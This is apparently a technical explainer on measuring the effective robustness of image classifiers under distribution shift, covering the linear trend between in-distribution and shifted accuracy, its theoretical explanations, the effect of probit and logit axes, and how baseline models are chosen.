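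Ponnock uses "effective robustness" for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, rather than for ρ. This ratio rises with longer training, while ρ, which is based on a fitted line, falls. Ponnock also compares saved copies of the models at equal ID accuracy, which avoids the disagreement. The second bracket in the formula for τ is then zero, and the difference in OOD accuracy equals the difference in ρ whatever line one fits.

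### Models without a counterpart

Some models have no τ because there is no original model to compare them with. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions and did not make by modifying an ImageNet classifier. CLIP can label ImageNet pictures from the names of the classes, which makes it a zero-shot model, one that people apply to a task without training it on that task's data.

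The cleanest solution is to build the missing counterpart by training the same network on the same images differently, but this is expensive for a model of this size. Without that counterpart, it is better to report OOD accuracy alongside ρ than to subtract the accuracy of a conveniently chosen ResNet. ρ also needs careful interpretation because, according to *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, using ImageNet as the only ID test set can exaggerate the effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP models. If someone later fine-tunes the zero-shot model, the zero-shot model becomes the original in a new pair, and the fine-tuned model has a well-defined τ.

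### A recent example with rotated features

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) make a paired comparison without a fitted line. They modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to make it equivariant to quarter-turns, so rotating the picture by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed, known way. They trained both versions from scratch three times on each of nine datasets. The equivariant version was more accurate in all 27 pairs, by 10.26 points on average. For three of the datasets, they also tested the models on pictures from another source.

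| Training data and shifted test set | Gain on source validation data (points) | Gain on shifted data, τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets, tested on Tsinghua Dogs | +15.22 | +15.26 |
| PCam tissue images, tested on Camelyon17 | +1.85 | +2.25 |
| SUN397 scenes, tested on Places365 | +2.74 | +1.49 |

The two models are closely but not perfectly matched. They have the same depth, output size and training data, but the equivariant one has about a sixth of the parameters and was trained with a learning rate roughly three times higher. The higher rate is justifiable because the equivariant network did not train well without it. The difference in size is a more serious concern, since a smaller network may overfit less on a small dataset. In a tighter comparison within the study, between two equivariant versions with identical parameter counts, keeping the orientation information added 4.97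 points on the source data.

Hölzl and colleagues fit a line relating the accuracy gain to the size of the training set, but not one relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy, so their results give τ but not ρ. They show that the gains carry over to new pictures, which was one of their aims, but not that the equivariant network is more robust than its ID accuracy implies. For the dog pictures, whether it is more robust in this sense depends on the slope of the OOD-against-ID line. If each point gained on Oxford Pets normally came with 0.7 points on Tsinghua Dogs, the expected gain would be 10.7 points and the change would have raised ρ by about 4.6. If it came with 1.3 points, the expected gain would be 19.8 and ρ would have fallen by about 4.5.

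One could find the slope by training a few dozen ordinary networks of different sizes on Oxford Pets, which has only a few thousand training pictures, and testing them on both datasets. The ID accuracy would have to cover only the breeds the two datasets share, since Oxford Pets also contains cats.

After training on ImageNet, the equivariant network is 4.45 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary ConvNeXt. If the ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy is 80%, the ImageNetV2 line from the worked example predicts this gap for a model about 3.7 points less accurate on ImageNet. If the equivariant network's actual ImageNet deficit is smaller than that, its effective robustness is also lower than the ordinary network's, and if the deficit is larger, its effective robustness is higher.

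## Mathematical explanations of the straight line

Effective robustness depends on a fitted line, but the definition of accuracy doesn't imply that models fall on one. Older theory, as Miller and colleagues describe it, bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two data distributions. This bound allows a model to lie anywhere in a band around equal accuracy. Real models lose a large and predictable amount of accuracy, so explaining the line requires further assumptions about the images or the models.

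### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues gave the simplest explanation alongside their ImageNet replication. They assume that each picture has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ is the probit. They also assume that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

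A model's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − t) over the pictures. Φ(s − t) is the probability that a standard normal draw Z is below s − t, which is the same as Z + t being below s. Since Z and t are independent and normal, their sum is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

and the probit of the accuracy is a linear function of skill. With two test sets, one can solve the first set's equation for s and put the result into the second's:

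Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)  and  v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u depends only on the spread of difficulty in each set, and it is below 1 when the new set has the larger spread. The intercept v depends on the difference in mean difficulty between the sets and on the spread of the new set.

The account can come close to real results. If both sets have a spread of 1 and the new pictures are harder by half a unit on average, a model with 76% accuracy on the original set gets 63.8% on the new one, and a model with 90% gets 82.3%. The ImageNetV2 line from the earlier worked example predicts 64.0% and 82.3%. The match is worse for weak models. At 60% ID accuracy, the account gives 46.0% and the line gives 47.1%.

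A change in mean difficulty also explains most of the line's steepness on CIFAR-10. The slope was 1.69 with accuracies in percentages, but on the probit scale a line through the PyramidNet and the random-features model has a slope of about 1.04, so the two CIFAR-10 test sets could have nearly the same spread of difficulty.

This doesn't show that difficulty works this way. Recht and colleagues say that nobody should take their model for the true explanation. Many combinations of means and spreads produce the same two numbers, u and v, that define a fitted line. For example, with a spread of 2 in both sets, a difference of 0.79 in mean difficulty gives the same line as the half-unit difference above.

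One can always stretch a difficulty scale until one test set looks normal, but the explanation also requires the same scale to make the second set normal and give every model a success curve of the same shape. *Image difficulty NeurIPS 2023 Dataset Track* (2023) measured how long people need to see a picture to recognise it, and found that ImageNet and ObjectNet contain too few hard pictures. This doesn't necessarily count against the assumption of normality, because difficulty for people need not be difficulty for models.

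That last requirement matters most for ρ. In this account, models differ by only one number, so the same pictures are hard for every model and ρ is always zero. Suppose one model's success falls half as steeply with difficulty, so that its probability of being right is Φ((s − t)/2). If it has 76% accuracy on the original set in the example, it gets 68.5% on the new one, 4.7 points above the line. It is less accurate than comparable models on easy pictures and more accurate on hard ones, and the shift adds hard ones. The viewing-time study reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Their accuracy falls least as pictures get harder for people.

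### Models that get the same pictures right

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares which pictures each model labels correctly, without using a difficulty scale. Its central quantity is the dominance probability of a pair of models, which is the share of pictures that the less accurate model labels correctly and the more accurate one gets wrong. When this is zero, the more accurate model correctly labels every picture that the less accurate one does.

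Two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% and independent mistakes would have a dominance probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Among 66 ImageNet models from the 2019 replication, every pair had a dominance probability below 9%, and 76% of pairs were below 5%. The dominance probability tended to be lower for pairs with a larger difference in accuracy.

Similar mistakes aren't enough by themselves, so Mania and Sra also limit the size of the shift. Any three models produce eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers on a picture. Two of these, all right and all wrong, don't matter here, because changing them moves the three OOD accuracies up or down together. For each of the other six, let p be the pattern's share of the original distribution and q its share of the shifted one. The distributions are close if every triple of models satisfies

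(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

for small constants δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂. In other words, no pattern becomes much rarer or much more common. The pictures can change a great deal in other ways, as long as these shares stay about the same.

To see why the models then lie near a line, take three models in order of accuracy, with dominance probabilities of zero, and set ν₁ and ν₂ to zero as well. Let p₂₃ be the share of original pictures that only the two better models get right, and p₃ the share that only the best model gets right. From the first model to the second, ID accuracy rises by p₂₃ and OOD accuracy by q₂₃, so the slope between their points is q₂₃/p₂₃. Between the second and the third it is q₃/p₃. Closeness keeps both ratios between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so the path through the three points can't bend sharply. The middle model's vertical distance from the line through the other two is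 at most

(δ₁ + δ₂) · p₂₃ · p₃ / (p₂₃ + p₃)

and nonzero ν₁ and ν₂ add a little to this.

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra estimated δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008 from 274,560 patterns. Without the most extreme 5% of patterns, δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005 are enough. The table gives the resulting guarantees for three models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy, using the best line for the three.

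| Dominance probability | Constants cover | Largest distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all patterns | 2.7 |
| up to 5% | all patterns | 4.2 |
| up to 5% | 95% of patterns | 2.3 |

Two invented cases show that both conditions are necessary. In the first, the models are perfectly ordered on both test sets, but the shift is large, and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. In the second, the shift is no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but the models make independent mistakes. The same starting accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a related case in which trained models rely on a spurious correlation, using a feature that goes along with the label without defining it. These models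 agree with one another more often, but their accuracies form a moon-shaped curve.

The argument explains why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to it. On the probit scale, every ImageNet model in the set is within about one point of the fitted line, which is closer than any bound in the table guarantees. For a whole testbed, with accuracies from 21% to 83% and the constants that cover all patterns, the theorem's bound loosens to nearly 11 points, even if every dominance probability is zero. On CIFAR-10 the measured δ₂ is 1.7. Mania and Sra acknowledge that this gives a poor guarantee, although the models there follow a line just as closely.

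The closeness condition is also somewhat circular. Researchers estimate it from the same right and wrong answers that determine the accuracies, and for perfectly ordered models, similar ratios of q to p are almost the same thing as similar slopes. The argument adds a reason to look at individual mistakes, but it doesn't explain why models make the same ones. Mania and Sra don't know whether the training data, the kinds of model or something else is responsible.

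### Gaussian data and random shifts

Miller and colleagues derive a line from the geometry of the data. In their model there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1 and equally common. The features x of an example are a list of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes the mean vector and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + rΔ  and  σ′ = γσ

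The factor α scales the original signal, γ scales the noise, and r is the size of a movement in a random direction Δ, a vector of length 1. (The paper uses β for r.)

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θ·x of the features and returns its sign. Since the sum is normally distributed within each class, the ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The same calculation for the shifted data gives

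Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (r/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term on the right is a line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights happen to point along the random direction. In high dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is small. The theorem states that, if θ doesn't depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − ε

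|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (r/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/ε) / d)

Suppose r/(γσ) = 1, the slope is 0.7 and the ID accuracy is 90%, so the line predicts 81.5% accuracy under distribution shift. With 95% probability, the classifier is within 6 to 8 points of this prediction when d = 100, and within about 0.7 points when d = 10,000. This margin grows slowly with the number of classifiers. It has to be about 1.7 times as wide for the guarantee to hold for 1,000 classifiers at once.

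Any classifier trained only on the original data satisfies the independence condition, whatever the training method or the size of the training set. This describes the standard models in a testbed well. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but in the paper's simulation with 100,000 dimensions, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line.

However, the theorem's line has no intercept, so it matches ImageNetV2 poorly. Under the theorem, a model at 50% accuracy stays at 50%, and every other probit shrinks by the same factor. On the fitted ImageNetV2 line, the OOD probit is about half the ID probit at 76% accuracy and nearly three-quarters of it at 90%. A two-class theorem shouldn't be expected to give the numbers for a 1,000-class test, but it is useful for showing which changes to the assumptions destroy the line.

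Extra training data is one such change. If it carries information about Δ, the weights can point along the shift and the second term no longer vanishes. In another simulation, adding 50 or 100 examples from a source related to the shifted data raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. An adversarial shift aimed at particular models also breaks the independence, because Δ can then point directly against their weights. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives conditions under which a learned classifier can break the line without an adversary: the classifier puts weight on nuisance features, the average shift pushes these features against the weights, and the classifier's margin is small.

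### Why a change in covariance breaks the line

The theorem also assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction. Let its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, be different in different directions, and let the shift add equal noise of variance n² everywhere. The ratio of the ID probit to the OOD probit is then

√(1 + n²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ))

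which differs between classifiers unless Σ was the same in all directions to begin with. There is no single slope any more.

In a small example, one classifier uses a feature with variance 1 and another uses a feature with variance 0.01. Both have 84.1% ID accuracy, because the second feature's signal is smaller by the same factor as its noise. If the shift adds noise of variance 1 to both features, the first classifier falls to 76.0% and the second to 54.0%. Their equal ID accuracy does not predict this difference. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, helps in this setting, and Miller and colleagues confirm in simulation that it raises OOD accuracy.

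If the shift instead multiplies the whole covariance by one number, the relationship stays linear. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the test images. When the noise was equally large in every direction, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, though 0.93 is still well below the 0.99 of the best natural shifts, and neural networks don't classify by a weighted sum of pixels. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) revisits these Gaussian conditions and finds that accuracies fall closer to a line when models adapt to the test data.

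### Later theory for regression and classification

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) prove an exact linear relation for squared error instead of accuracy. They study networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and fixed and training fits only the output weights. The analysis assumes that the input dimension, the training set and the network all grow together. Without regularisation, and with more random features than training examples, the error on the shifted data is a linear function of the error on the original data as the network's size varies. With fewer features than examples, the relation is strongly curved.

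The theory also predicts the slope of the line. If the overall scale of the data stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift, which moves variance towards directions that varied little in training, and at most 1 for an easy one. ImageNet results match the predicted direction. The slope is above 1 for greyscale pictures and below 1 for the pictures that workers selected most often. But this is weak support for the theory, because the difficulty model gives the same pattern for accurate models when accuracy is expressed in percentages.

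LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, treat classification directly. They study linear models with ridge regularisation on high-dimensional Gaussian data. If the shifted data has no directions that were absent from training, the two error rates satisfy

log tan(π · OOD error) = log tan(π · ID error) + ½ log k

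where k is above 1 when the shift emphasises features that the model learned poorly. With k = 5, an ID error of 10% becomes 20%, and one of 30% becomes 40%. The log-tan scale is very close in shape to the probit, so this is another derivation of a line on stretched axes, with a slope of exactly 1. New directions in the shifted data turn the line into a curve that still rises steadily but has a floor. With the values in one of their simulations, the OOD error can't go below about 11% even when the ID error is zero.

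The relation holds across different sample sizes, amounts of label noise and regularisation strengths, which may be why changing these settings moves real models along the line. It fails when the logistic or hinge loss, two common training objectives, replaces the error rate, so accuracy is a safer basis for ρ than loss. Under the theory, models with different features should follow different curves, and LeJeune and colleagues saw this when they trained several networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a harder digit set. The theory therefore doesn't explain why so many different ImageNet architectures share one line. Explaining that still seems to need something like Mania and Sra's account, in which models make similar mistakes.

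### Reading ρ in the light of these accounts

The same value of ρ can have several causes. A model may make different mistakes from the baseline models, its order of pictures from easiest to hardest may differ from theirs, or the shift may not meet the conditions that produce a line.

For two models with equal ID accuracy, dominance probability puts a rough limit on how far ρ can differ. Suppose that, on a share D of the original pictures, the first model is right and the second wrong, and that the reverse holds on an equal share. Under closeness, their OOD accuracies can then differ by about (δ₁ + δ₂)D, plus the small allowances. With D = 5% and the constants that cover all ImageNetV2 patterns, this is 3.5 points. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes is 2.9 points above a standard ResNet-50 of almost equal ID accuracy, so this gap doesn't require an unusually dissimilar model. It could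 come from ordinary disagreements, if the shift happens to make those where the ResNet-152 is right more common than those where the ResNet-50 is right.

On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.7 points more accurate than the plain one, although their ID accuracy is nearly the same. The plain model is wrong on only 7.9% of the original pictures, so the pictures that only the augmented model gets right make up at most 7.9% of that set. On ImageNet-R, they make up at least 10.7%. The shift therefore increased the share of pictures that only the augmented model gets right, whatever the two models learned.

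Mania and Sra guess that CLIP is robust because it differs from earlier models, an idea that Andreassen and colleagues later pursued by measuring dominance in pretrained models. Extra data could also help by carrying information about the shift, as in the Gaussian model.

Sorting the shifted pictures by how many standard models get them right can narrow down the explanation further. If a new model gains on pictures that most standard models miss and loses on those that most get right, its accuracy probably falls less steeply as pictures get harder. If its gains have little to do with how the standard models perform, different pictures are probably hard for it. If the standard models are scattered far from the line, the shift probably breaks the assumptions that predict a line.

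## What changes when the same accuracies are fitted on different axes

A model's effective robustness depends on the scale on which researchers draw the baseline as a straight line. They can plot accuracies on raw axes, marked in plain percentages, or on probit or logit axes, which stretch both ends. Comparing the three takes no new training or testing, only a new fit. Andreassen and colleagues did this for the models from the two replications, plus a few weak ones, and got these values of R²:

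| Axes | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

They used the logit from then on because it had the highest R² on both datasets. Taori and colleagues add that the logit makes gains at high accuracy look larger, and they regard those gains as greater progress. Miller and colleagues preferred the probit.

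### Why a small difference in R² can matter

ρ measures a model's distance from the fitted line, so the remaining error matters even when R² is as high as 0.984. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical distance from the line as a share of the spread in OOD accuracy. For ImageNet, this is 13% on raw axes, 7% on probit axes and 6% on logit axes. For CIFAR-10, it is 14%, 6% and 4%, respectively.

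The line fitted to raw accuracies is also systematically wrong. In percentages, the ImageNet relationship gets steeper as accuracy rises, so a straight line runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle. This barely affects R², because most ImageNet models have ID accuracies between about 70% and 85%, where all three lines nearly agree. The lines diverge at the top of the range, where a new model with record accuracy lies.

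The three R² values aren't strictly comparable, because each measures variation in different units. It would be fairer to convert every prediction back to a percentage and compare the errors in percentage points. The gap between the raw axes and the probit or logit axes is probably large enough to remain after this conversion, but the 0.001 gap between probit and logit on ImageNet is too small to mean anything.

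### Extending the lines to 90%

The published ImageNet line predicts 47.1% OOD accuracy at 60% ID accuracy and 64.0% at 76%. Suppose someone draws a raw straight line through those two predictions. It rises by about 1.053 points for each point of ID accuracy, so at 90% it gives

64.0 + 14 × 1.053 = 78.7%

The logit line gives 82.3%. An ordinary model with that score would have a ρ of zero on logit axes but +3.6 on raw axes, which is higher than the ρ of any model in the 2020 list. The table extends the raw line further and adds a probit line through the same two points.

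| ID accuracy (%) | Raw prediction (%) | Probit prediction (%) | Logit prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| 60 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 76 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 90 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| 98 | 87.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |

A least-squares fit is slightly more accurate than a line through two points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the raw accuracies of their whole ImageNet testbed predicts 79.7% accuracy under shift for a model with 90% on the original test set, which would still give the ordinary model an effective robustness of +2.6 points.

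The effect is large enough to change how real models rank. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) has 88.3% ID accuracy and about 80.8% on ImageNetV2. Its ρ is +1.1 on logit axes but would be about +3.0 with a line fitted on raw accuracies. For the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, whose 76.2% ID accuracy is mid-range, the same switch only changes ρ from +2.1 to about +1.9. The ResNet-152 therefore ranks above EfficientNet-L2 in effective robustness on logit axes but below it on raw axes.

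### Predicting models left out of the fit

Those calculations assume the logit line is correct. A rough test without that assumption is to draw each line through two real models and see how well it predicts the accuracies of others. The table does this with AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on ImageNetV2) and VGG-19 with batch normalisation (74.2% and 61.9%), using the accuracies from Recht and colleagues.

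| Model left out | ID accuracy (%) | Raw prediction (%) | Probit prediction (%) | Logit prediction (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 24.1 |

For PNASNet, at the top of the range, the predictions on both stretched scales are within 0.2 points of the measured accuracy, while the raw prediction falls outside the 95% interval of 71.3 to 73.1%. For the model at the bottom, all three predictions miss, with the raw line 1.7 points too low and the logit line 2.0 points too high, so this result is no reason to prefer the logit. But the model isn't a neural network, and a single model can be off the line for reasons unrelated to the axes.

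The CIFAR-10 results are similarly mixed. For the PyramidNet, the most accurate model in that replication, the published raw line predicts 93.6% and the logit line 95.0%. The model scored 95.5%, with an interval of 94.5 to 96.4%, so its ρ is distinguishable from zero only on raw axes. For the weakest model, a random-features classifier that scored 67.9%, the raw line is almost exactly right and the logit line is 2.4 points too high. But the two lines come from slightly different sets of models, and the raw line is unusable at low accuracy because it predicts 0% at 43% ID accuracy, where a classifier would still label many of the new images correctly.

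### Why logit and probit give nearly the same answer

Both functions are zero at 50% and stretch the scale symmetrically on either side. Multiplying every value on an axis by the same constant doesn't change whether points lie on a straight line, so the two scales could only disagree if their ratio varied. Over most of the range it hardly does:

| Accuracy (%) | Logit | Probit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
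| 60 | 0.405 | 0.253 | 1.60 |
| 76 | 1.153 | 0.706 | 1.63 |
| 90 | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.71 |
| 99 | 4.595 | 2.326 | 1.98 |
| 99.9 | 6.907 | 3.090 | 2.24 |

The disagreement grows slowly as ID accuracy rises. With the two-point lines above, the logit prediction exceeds the probit one by 0.6 points at 90% ID accuracy and by 0.8 at 98%. At 99.5% the gap shrinks to 0.4 points because both predictions are close to 100%, so error rates are a better comparison. The probit line predicts that the model will misclassify 1.7% of the shifted pictures and the logit line predicts 1.2%, about a quarter fewer.

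For image classifiers tested on ImageNetV2, the choice between probit and logit axes matters less than the half-point variation between training runs. The choice could matter for tasks where good models make only a few errors per thousand examples, or where most models get only a few percent of examples right.

### What a refit can settle

Refitting on several axes tests how much ρ depends on the choice of scale. The ResNet-152 keeps roughly the same ρ on all three, so the scale isn't what makes it look robust. The EfficientNet's ρ triples, so a paper that makes a claim about how large that ρ is should say that the value depends partly on the axes.

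A refit can't show which scale is correct. For any smooth curve that rises steadily and lies below the line of equal accuracy, some stretching of the two axes makes it straight, so a good fit on one shift is weak evidence for the scale used. The evidence would be stronger if one scale straightened the results for many shifts, or if it kept predicting the accuracy of models left out of the fit. Logit axes have done reasonably well on both tests, but so have probit axes.

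Recht and colleagues' difficulty model leads to the probit only because it uses normal curves, and they call their choice of success curve "somewhat arbitrary". Replacing some of the normal curves with logistic ones would lead to something closer to the logit.

### Points or logit units

There is a second choice of scale after the fit. Effective robustness is in percentage points, but one could instead leave the residual, the vertical distance from the line, in logits:

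residual = logit(OOD accuracy) − logit(predicted OOD accuracy)

A logit residual of 0.2 means that the odds of a correct answer are e^0.2, or 1.22, times what the line predicts. The gain in percentage points depends on the model's ID accuracy. At 60% ID accuracy, the published ImageNet line predicts a logit of −0.116, and adding 0.2 gives 0.084, which raises the accuracy from 47.1% to 52.1%. At 90%, the predicted logit is 1.537, and adding 0.2 raises the accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0%.

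| ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD (%) | OOD with +0.2 logits (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 | 17.2 | +2.7 |
| 60 | 47.1 | 52.1 | +5.0 |
| 76 | 64.0 | 68.4 | +4.5 |
| 90 | 82.3 | 85.0 | +2.7 |
| 98 | 95.7 | 96.4 | +0.8 |

So ρ can fall by almost half, from 5.0 points to 2.7, as a model improves from 60% to 90% accuracy, even though its advantage on the fitted logit scale stays the same. Anyone who tracks ρ over a training run or a series of ever larger models has to allow for this. But the change of units alone doesn't reduce ρ to zero, so if ρ vanishes at 90% accuracy, the model has lost its advantage on the logit scale too.

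The units can also change how models rank. In the 2020 list, a ResNet-18 trained with extra data has a ρ of +1.74 percentage points at 73.3% ID accuracy, and a large ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures has +1.54 at 85.1%. If the predictions still come from the published line but the gaps are measured in logits, they are about 0.074 and 0.085, so the order reverses. On either scale, the difference between the two models is no larger than the noise between training runs, so it is reasonable to call them equally robust.

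Residuals in percentage points are easier to interpret. At any accuracy, an effective robustness of 3 points means 300 more correct answers in 10,000 than the line predicts. Logit residuals are better for testing whether a model's advantage persists as it becomes more accurate, since they don't shrink merely because few errors remain. However, they magnify sampling error when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 0.5 points, or 0.02 logits. Near 99%, it falls to 0.1 points but rises to 0.10 logits. A model that gets every picture right or every picture wrong has no finite logit.

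When effective robustness is averaged over several shifts in percentage points, shifts on which models score near 50% tend to dominate, because the same logit advantage gives the largest difference in points there. When it is averaged in logits or probits, a given change on that scale counts equally for every shift, but noise from shifts with accuracies near 0% or 100% gets more weight.

Ponnock recently left residuals on the fitted scale in a late check on the vision-transformer experiments, replacing the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy with the average residual over four shifts, in probit units. For two of the random seeds, the switch reversed the sign of the gap between the fine-tuned models and those that had copied attention patterns. The main conclusions didn't depend on this, because they rest on comparisons at equal or nearly equal ID accuracy. Ponnock doesn't propose the residuals as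 a replacement measure, since the baseline had only 24 models, all with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%. Over such a narrow range, all three kinds of axes would fit about equally well, and the slope of the line is hard to estimate on any of them.

### Accuracy near the level of guessing

Logit and probit axes run from 0% to 100%, but few models score below chance, which is 1/k for k equally common classes. This makes little difference when there are many classes. At 0.1% ID accuracy, which is chance on ImageNet, the published logit line predicts 0.105% on ImageNetV2, almost exactly what guessing would score. The CIFAR-10 line is nearly as close, predicting 9.1% where guessing would score 10%. This is partly because the fits include weak models, which pull the lines towards chance accuracy.

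With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy on both test sets. The logit of 50% is zero, so the predicted logit for a guesser is the intercept b. If a two-class task had the same coefficients as ImageNet, the baseline at 50% ID accuracy would be expit(−0.4896), or 38.0%, and a model that guesses at random would have an effective robustness of +12 points. A line fitted to real two-class results would give a less extreme figure, but any line with an intercept well below zero makes weak models look robust near 50% ID accuracy, because their accuracy under shift can't fall much below 50%.

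One remedy is to rescale the accuracies before taking logits:

a′ = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This rescaling maps the accuracy of guessing to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. In a two-class task, 75% becomes 50%, because it is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. With 1,000 classes, no accuracy above the level of guessing changes by more than 0.1 points. Rescaling has its own problems near the level of guessing. In a two-class task, an increase from 51% to 52% becomes an increase from 2% to 4%, or 0.71 logits, even though the difference could easily be luck on a small test set. A model below 50% has no logit after rescaling, and a shift can push models below 50% if it reverses a cue they relied on.

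How images are selected can create a floor even with many classes. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues plotted these accuracies on logit axes and still found a sharp bend, so they fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

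Changing the axes can't make a line fit well when models with the same ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracies, because those models stay in a vertical column however the axes are scaled. Miller and colleagues found this pattern on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in patches of tissue, where the OOD images come from a different hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

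### Relations that stay curved

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang and co-authors trained 500 models on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. They compared accuracy on a group of pictures that was common in training with accuracy on a rare group. All six plots were curved on raw axes, and switching to probit axes straightened three of them.

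The three that stayed curved all had a spurious correlation in the training data. In one, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors, so the background was a good clue to the label. All three were also two-class tasks, so the 50% accuracy floor might be what bends the curve. The best evidence against this is a pair of datasets built from the same four CIFAR-10 classes, both labeled by whether the thing pictured moves by air or by land. In the first, 90% of the air pictures showed airplanes and 90% of the land pictures showed horses, so a model could get 90% of the labels right just by telling vehicles from animals. In the second, 90% of the pictures showed vehicles, whether air or land, so that distinction didn't help. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both datasets, but only the first stayed curved.

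There is also a mathematical reason why logit and probit axes don't straighten some of these curves. In part of the range, models with higher accuracy on the common group had lower accuracy on the rare one, and beyond a turning point both accuracies rose together. Logit and probit always turn a higher accuracy into a higher number, so a curve that falls and then rises will still do so on the new axes.

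This doesn't rule out a measure like ρ, because the baseline β can be any function that predicts OOD accuracy well. Taori and colleagues say that other shifts may need other trends. One could fit a smooth curve, or compare each model with standard models of nearly the same ID accuracy. With either method, the choice of axes would hardly matter within the range of the baseline models. But a flexible curve needs many more standard models, spread over the whole range. Where they are sparse, the curve will bend towards the few that are there, and past the most accurate of them its predictions are even less reliable than a straight line's.

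## Which models belong in the baseline

The baseline curve describes only the standard models it is fitted to, so the choice of those models determines what an effective robustness of zero means. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from collections of existing models, which researchers can study without training new ones. But these models differ in many ways at once, so a collection can show that a model is off the curve but not why.

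### The 2020 testbed

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet models and tested them in 213 settings, which came to about a billion predictions. They sorted the models by how their makers had trained them:

- Standard models learned only from the 1,000-class ImageNet training set, with no specific focus on robustness. They range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and the paper counts 78 of them.
- Robustness models use adversarial training, special alterations of the training pictures, or changes to the network. In 27 of them the change is an anti-aliasing filter, which smooths the network's internal signals before it shrinks them.
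- Extra-data models used substantially more pictures than the ImageNet training set, such as a billion from Instagram or the full ImageNet collection with its 21,841 classes.

Researchers fit the baseline β only to the standard models. If they included models with a robustness technique, they would be comparing the technique partly with itself, and a technique that worked would look weaker the more of the fitted models used it. For a model trained on extra data, such as Instagram images, it also isn't clear that the ImageNet test set is the in-distribution one, so later work compares such models on several reference test sets.

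Which models count as "standard" is partly a matter of convention. EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment or the similar RandAugment count as standard. ResNets trained with CutMix, mixup (which blends two pictures) or cutout (which masks part of a picture) count as robustness models, although people use all five methods to raise ordinary accuracy. The seven models with CutMix, mixup or cutout have an average ρ of about −0.8 on ImageNetV2. Moving them into the baseline would lower the line by less than 0.1 points on average, so this decision hardly matters.

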